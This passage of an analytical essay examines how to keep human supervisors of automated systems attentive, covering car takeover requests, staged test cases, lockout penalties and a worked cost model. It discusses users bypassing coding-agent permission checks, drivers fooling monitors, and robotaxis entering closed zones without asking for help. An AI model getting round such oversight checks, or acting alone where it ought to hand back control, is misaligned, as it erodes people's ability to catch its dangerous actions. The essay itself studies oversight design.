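A strict penalty is of limited use if the car can't detect inattention, and some drivers cheat the monitoring. IIHS tests for this by hanging an ankle weight on the steering wheel, covering the camera with foil and draping cheesecloth over the driver's face. Its *partial automation safeguards* ratings, first published in March 2024, gave none of the 14 systems the top score for monitoring the driver. Only General Motors' Super Cruise earned the top score for emergency procedures, which include the lockout, but its monitoring was rated poor.

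Regulators are nevertheless giving drivers more freedom in exchange for better monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes amendments that strengthen monitoring but let drivers keep their hands off the wheel in more situations and let the car start more maneuvers by itself. China and Norway asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each version adds new uses and isn't meant to correct safety problems in the last one. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that these systems were becoming too similar to cars that drive themselves. Countries adopted the amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

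### When drivers see the car make a mistake

Drivers may also pay more attention after the automation has failed. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, reports a test it ran with Dresden University of Technology in *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024). The researchers took 49 people for a 40-minute drive on a test track in a car the participants believed was driving itself. A safety driver in the passenger seat was actually controlling it with a hidden joystick. The participants read, wrote emails or did something else of their choice.

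After several uneventful laps, the car requested a takeover. Some participants saw a message explaining that a sensor was faulty, while for the others the request was a false alarm with no apparent cause. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

Before the first request, participants spent about 35% of the time watching the traffic and the relevant parts of the car. This rose to about 44% after a false alarm and 54% after the silent error.

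The explained request increased watching about as much as the false alarm did, so drivers may have watched more just because the interruption reminded them that they might have to drive, rather than because they thought the car was unreliable. The rise to 54% is also hard to attribute to the silent error, because that error always came second. Some of the rise could be due to the combined effect of two incidents, or to drivers growing tired of the book.

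The extra watching that followed the takeover request did little to help participants during the silent error. Nobody took over safely and in time. Six people reacted slightly late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. A clear request was much more useful. When the car requested a takeover, participants had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, though four didn't try to take over.

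The test lasted only minutes, and the effect of one bad experience may fade after the car drives well for a few weeks. A company could renew the effect by staging mistakes, but it would be reckless to let a car drift into oncoming traffic for this purpose. False alarms are safer to stage, although drivers who get many of them may stop believing real alarms.

The effect also has a drawback. Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away, but DEKRA points out that the drive becomes less comfortable when they feel the need to keep watching.

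### Planting test cases

Airport security can stage problems without creating danger by using software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener flags the weapon, the machine displays a message that it was a test. If the screener misses it, the machine reports the mistake. Screeners lose a little time on each test, and those who miss many may need more training.

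People can miss rare targets even when they are trying hard, and planted images address this problem. In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, short practice periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare ones. Part of the improvement came from people being more willing to say "yes", so false alarms also increased.

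Coding agents could use the same method to keep users attentive, by planting dangerous commands like those Anthropic's study used to measure attention. The program would occasionally show a planted command, tell the user immediately if they approved it, and then show the real command for them to decide on.

A penalty for missing tests can make reading prompts worthwhile for a user who would otherwise have little reason to read them. In the earlier example, reading a prompt took 15 seconds, one command in 1,000 was dangerous, and a careful reader spotted half of the dangerous ones. Suppose the user needs an hour to repair the damage from each dangerous command. Reading then saves only 1.8 seconds per prompt on average, so skipping it makes sense. Now suppose one prompt in 50 is a test, and a user who misses one has to do 30 minutes of training. Reading then saves another 18 seconds per prompt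 on average, which is enough to make it worthwhile.

Even careful readers miss half of the tests in this example. For every 1,000 prompts, they would spend about four hours reading and five hours in training, and on average they would catch one dangerous command per 2,000 prompts. That comes to about 18 hours for each dangerous command caught, more than twice the time for reading alone. This could be justified for commands that might wipe a company's database, but hardly for a hobby project. Feedback without compulsory training would take less time, but then users' only reason to read would be to avoid embarrassment.

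Users may also learn to recognize the tests. If every planted command deletes the whole disk, users can catch them all and still approve a command that quietly sends a password to a website. Tests also make the prompts less trustworthy, since the user can't be sure that a prompt shows a command the agent actually proposed. A user who refuses a command and learns that it was fake may treat the next alarming prompt as another test.

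Planting fake takeover requests in cars would be more dangerous than planting fake guns in baggage screening. A driver who grabs the wheel in response to a fake request can hit another car, while a screener who flags a fake gun only delays a suitcase.

### Making the AI less reliable

In 2020, the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans published a model of an organization that decides whether a person or an AI has the final say. The person can make an effort to learn more about each decision, but this is less worthwhile when the AI is likely to choose well anyway. If the organization needs the person's knowledge, it may therefore do better to invest less in the AI's reliability, or to give the person the final say even when the AI's goals are closer to the organization's.

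Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 résumés with recommendations from an AI. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés, were less likely to simply accept its recommendation and learned to work with it better. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, presumably because they had more knowledge to contribute when they made an effort.

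This is stronger evidence than most of the studies on car warnings, because the recruiters' decisions improved, not just their attention. But recruiters have time to think about each résumé and may notice things the AI has missed. A person who answers a request in ten seconds, or who has been watching a film for an hour, has much less to add. The recruiters also saw dozens of recommendations in a row, so they could learn how good the AI was, which is practice that an owner whose car fails once a year doesn't get.

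A less reliable fallback also differs from a less reliable AI that makes recommendations, because a recruiter can correct a bad recommendation, but nobody is left to step in when a driver hasn't responded and the automatic stop fails. In the supervisor model, a driver whose fallback fails half the time pays more attention only because he is in more danger, and the total of harm and effort roughly doubles. Athey, Bryan and Gans's argument requires the person's effort to make up for the weaker AI, and in this model it doesn't.

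### The case against costly fallbacks

The main objection is that a penalty applies regardless of why someone failed to respond. A timer can't be used to distinguish negligence from a driver's stroke, a remote worker's queue of six waiting cars or a programmer's failed internet connection. Penalizing people in these situations hurts them without changing what they do. A penalty may even harm careful drivers. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports that ten seconds is often enough to resume driving after a simple activity, but that people may need longer after a demanding one or in complicated traffic. Under a ten-second limit, a driver who spends 12 seconds understanding the scene would lose the automation, even though one who grabs the wheel after two seconds without looking would keep it.

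Penalties for slow answers can therefore produce careless answers that a fallback can't catch. The professional assessors in Dutch traffic jams tended to press the buttons first and work out the reason afterwards, even without the threat of a lockout. A programmer who loses something by leaving a prompt unanswered can avoid the loss by clicking "yes".

A penalty can also discourage the behavior it is supposed to encourage. Some Level 2 systems penalize drivers for helping to steer by switching off, so the driver has to turn them on again after every small correction. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to such systems are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems allow shared steering. This finding comes from a survey of what drivers say they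 would do, and different kinds of people may buy the two kinds of car.

People who find a safeguard annoying may disable or bypass it. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, although the prompts only took up users' time. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to avoid lockouts also stops getting the warnings. If the driver later falls ill, the car may not detect that nobody is responding.

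Finally, the penalty may create the danger that the fallback was meant to prevent. Slowing down in a live lane puts pressure on an inattentive driver but also endangers the people behind. Handing over the steering as punishment would be even more dangerous, which is why the order in the IIHS rules matters. Regulation No. 171 also reduces the risk by requiring cars with certain lane-change functions to be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane, if it is safe, before stopping on a motorway.

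The objection is weaker for locking drivers out of a Level 2 system after they have resumed control. IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, so a locked-out driver probably loses comfort rather than safety. There is no similar justification for removing an automatic stop or a check that blocks an agent's destructive commands.

### Ways to leave the stop safe

Regulators could charge a fee to the person or company that chose not to respond, instead of making the stop unpleasant for everyone. The car would stop as gently as it could, and someone would later review the cabin footage and charge a driver who had kept typing but not one who had fainted. This takes more work than an automatic lockout and requires a camera in the car, which many drivers would dislike. But regulators can refund a mistaken fee, and they can't undo a lockout that has already ended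 someone's trip.

The penalty for a fallback should fall on whoever could have acted differently. The FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. A fair scheme would therefore not penalize supervisors for missing requests that came too late or made no sense. If robotaxis blocked a road while a remote worker had six questions waiting, it would penalize the company rather than the worker.

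A system could also show supervisors how ignoring its requests affects other people. After a stop, a car could tell the driver that it had held up 40 vehicles for two minutes, and show the rear camera view. In the model, a driver who cared about the people behind as much as himself would respond far more often, without any penalty. Real drivers will care less than that, and none of the experiments on takeovers tested such a message. The message should wait until the car has stopped and the driver has calmed down, because a picture of an approaching lorry could make someone swerve.

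Another way to keep supervisors attentive is to send fewer and better requests. In the Tesla study, a sensor that could detect a resting hand would have made about half of the first-stage warnings unnecessary as reminders to hold the wheel. Drivers might then take the remaining warnings more seriously, although fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. Hossain and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence for making prompts more informative.

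When people add almost nothing, it may be best to stop asking them for help. Anthropic's testers caught hardly any of the dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Even if a penalty had made them twice as attentive, they would still have had to read a great deal for a small gain. But the human role can look useless simply because people are badly informed or badly motivated. Before removing it, a company should find out how well people do when they have a clear prompt, enough time and something at stake. It should also find out what the system will do alone, because robotaxis have driven into closed construction zones when they should have asked for help.

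### A lockout and fewer requests compared

In the earlier example, the driver's car stops in its lane when he ignores a request. Each stop does 1 unit of harm to him and 5 to the people behind, and attention is as tiring as before (*k* = 10). He receives ten requests over a few weeks.

His carmaker considers two changes. The first is a lockout after every missed request, which the driver finds as bad as a loss of 5. The second is better software that handles six of the ten situations without help, leaving four requests. To be cautious, we assume that fewer requests do not make him more attentive to each one.

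| | No change | Lockout | Fewer requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Probability of a response | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Missed requests | 9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Harm to the driver from stops | 9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Harm to other people | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| Loss from lockouts | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Effort | 0.5 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Total | 54.5 | 62 | 21.8 |

The lockout makes the driver six times as likely to respond and cuts the harm to other people by more than half. But the combined loss rises, because the driver puts in much more effort and is still locked out four times, which benefits nobody. His own loss rises from 9.5 to 42, so he has a strong reason to try to get around the monitor. If he instead paid the 5 units to the people behind him, he would be just as attentive, but the money would compensate them and the combined loss would be 42.

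A harsher lockout can work better, since a penalty does no harm if people always avoid it. If a lockout were as bad as a loss of 9, the driver would answer every request and the total would fall to 50. This assumes he can always answer. If he misses more than about one request in 21 because he is asleep, ill or otherwise unable to respond, the total is higher than with no lockout.

With fewer requests, the driver is just as inattentive, but the people behind him are slightly better off than with the first lockout. This result depends on how many situations the software can handle. If it could handle only three of the ten, he would miss 6.3 requests, and the lockout would protect other people better, although its total would still be higher.

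The software must also be right when it decides not to ask for help. Each request it removes saves 5.45 units. If a wrong decision leads to a crash that does 500 units of harm, the change is worthwhile only if the software is wrong in fewer than about one in 92 of the situations it takes over. A carmaker that can't show its software is this reliable should keep the requests, and it would be better to charge the driver for ignoring them than to lock him out.
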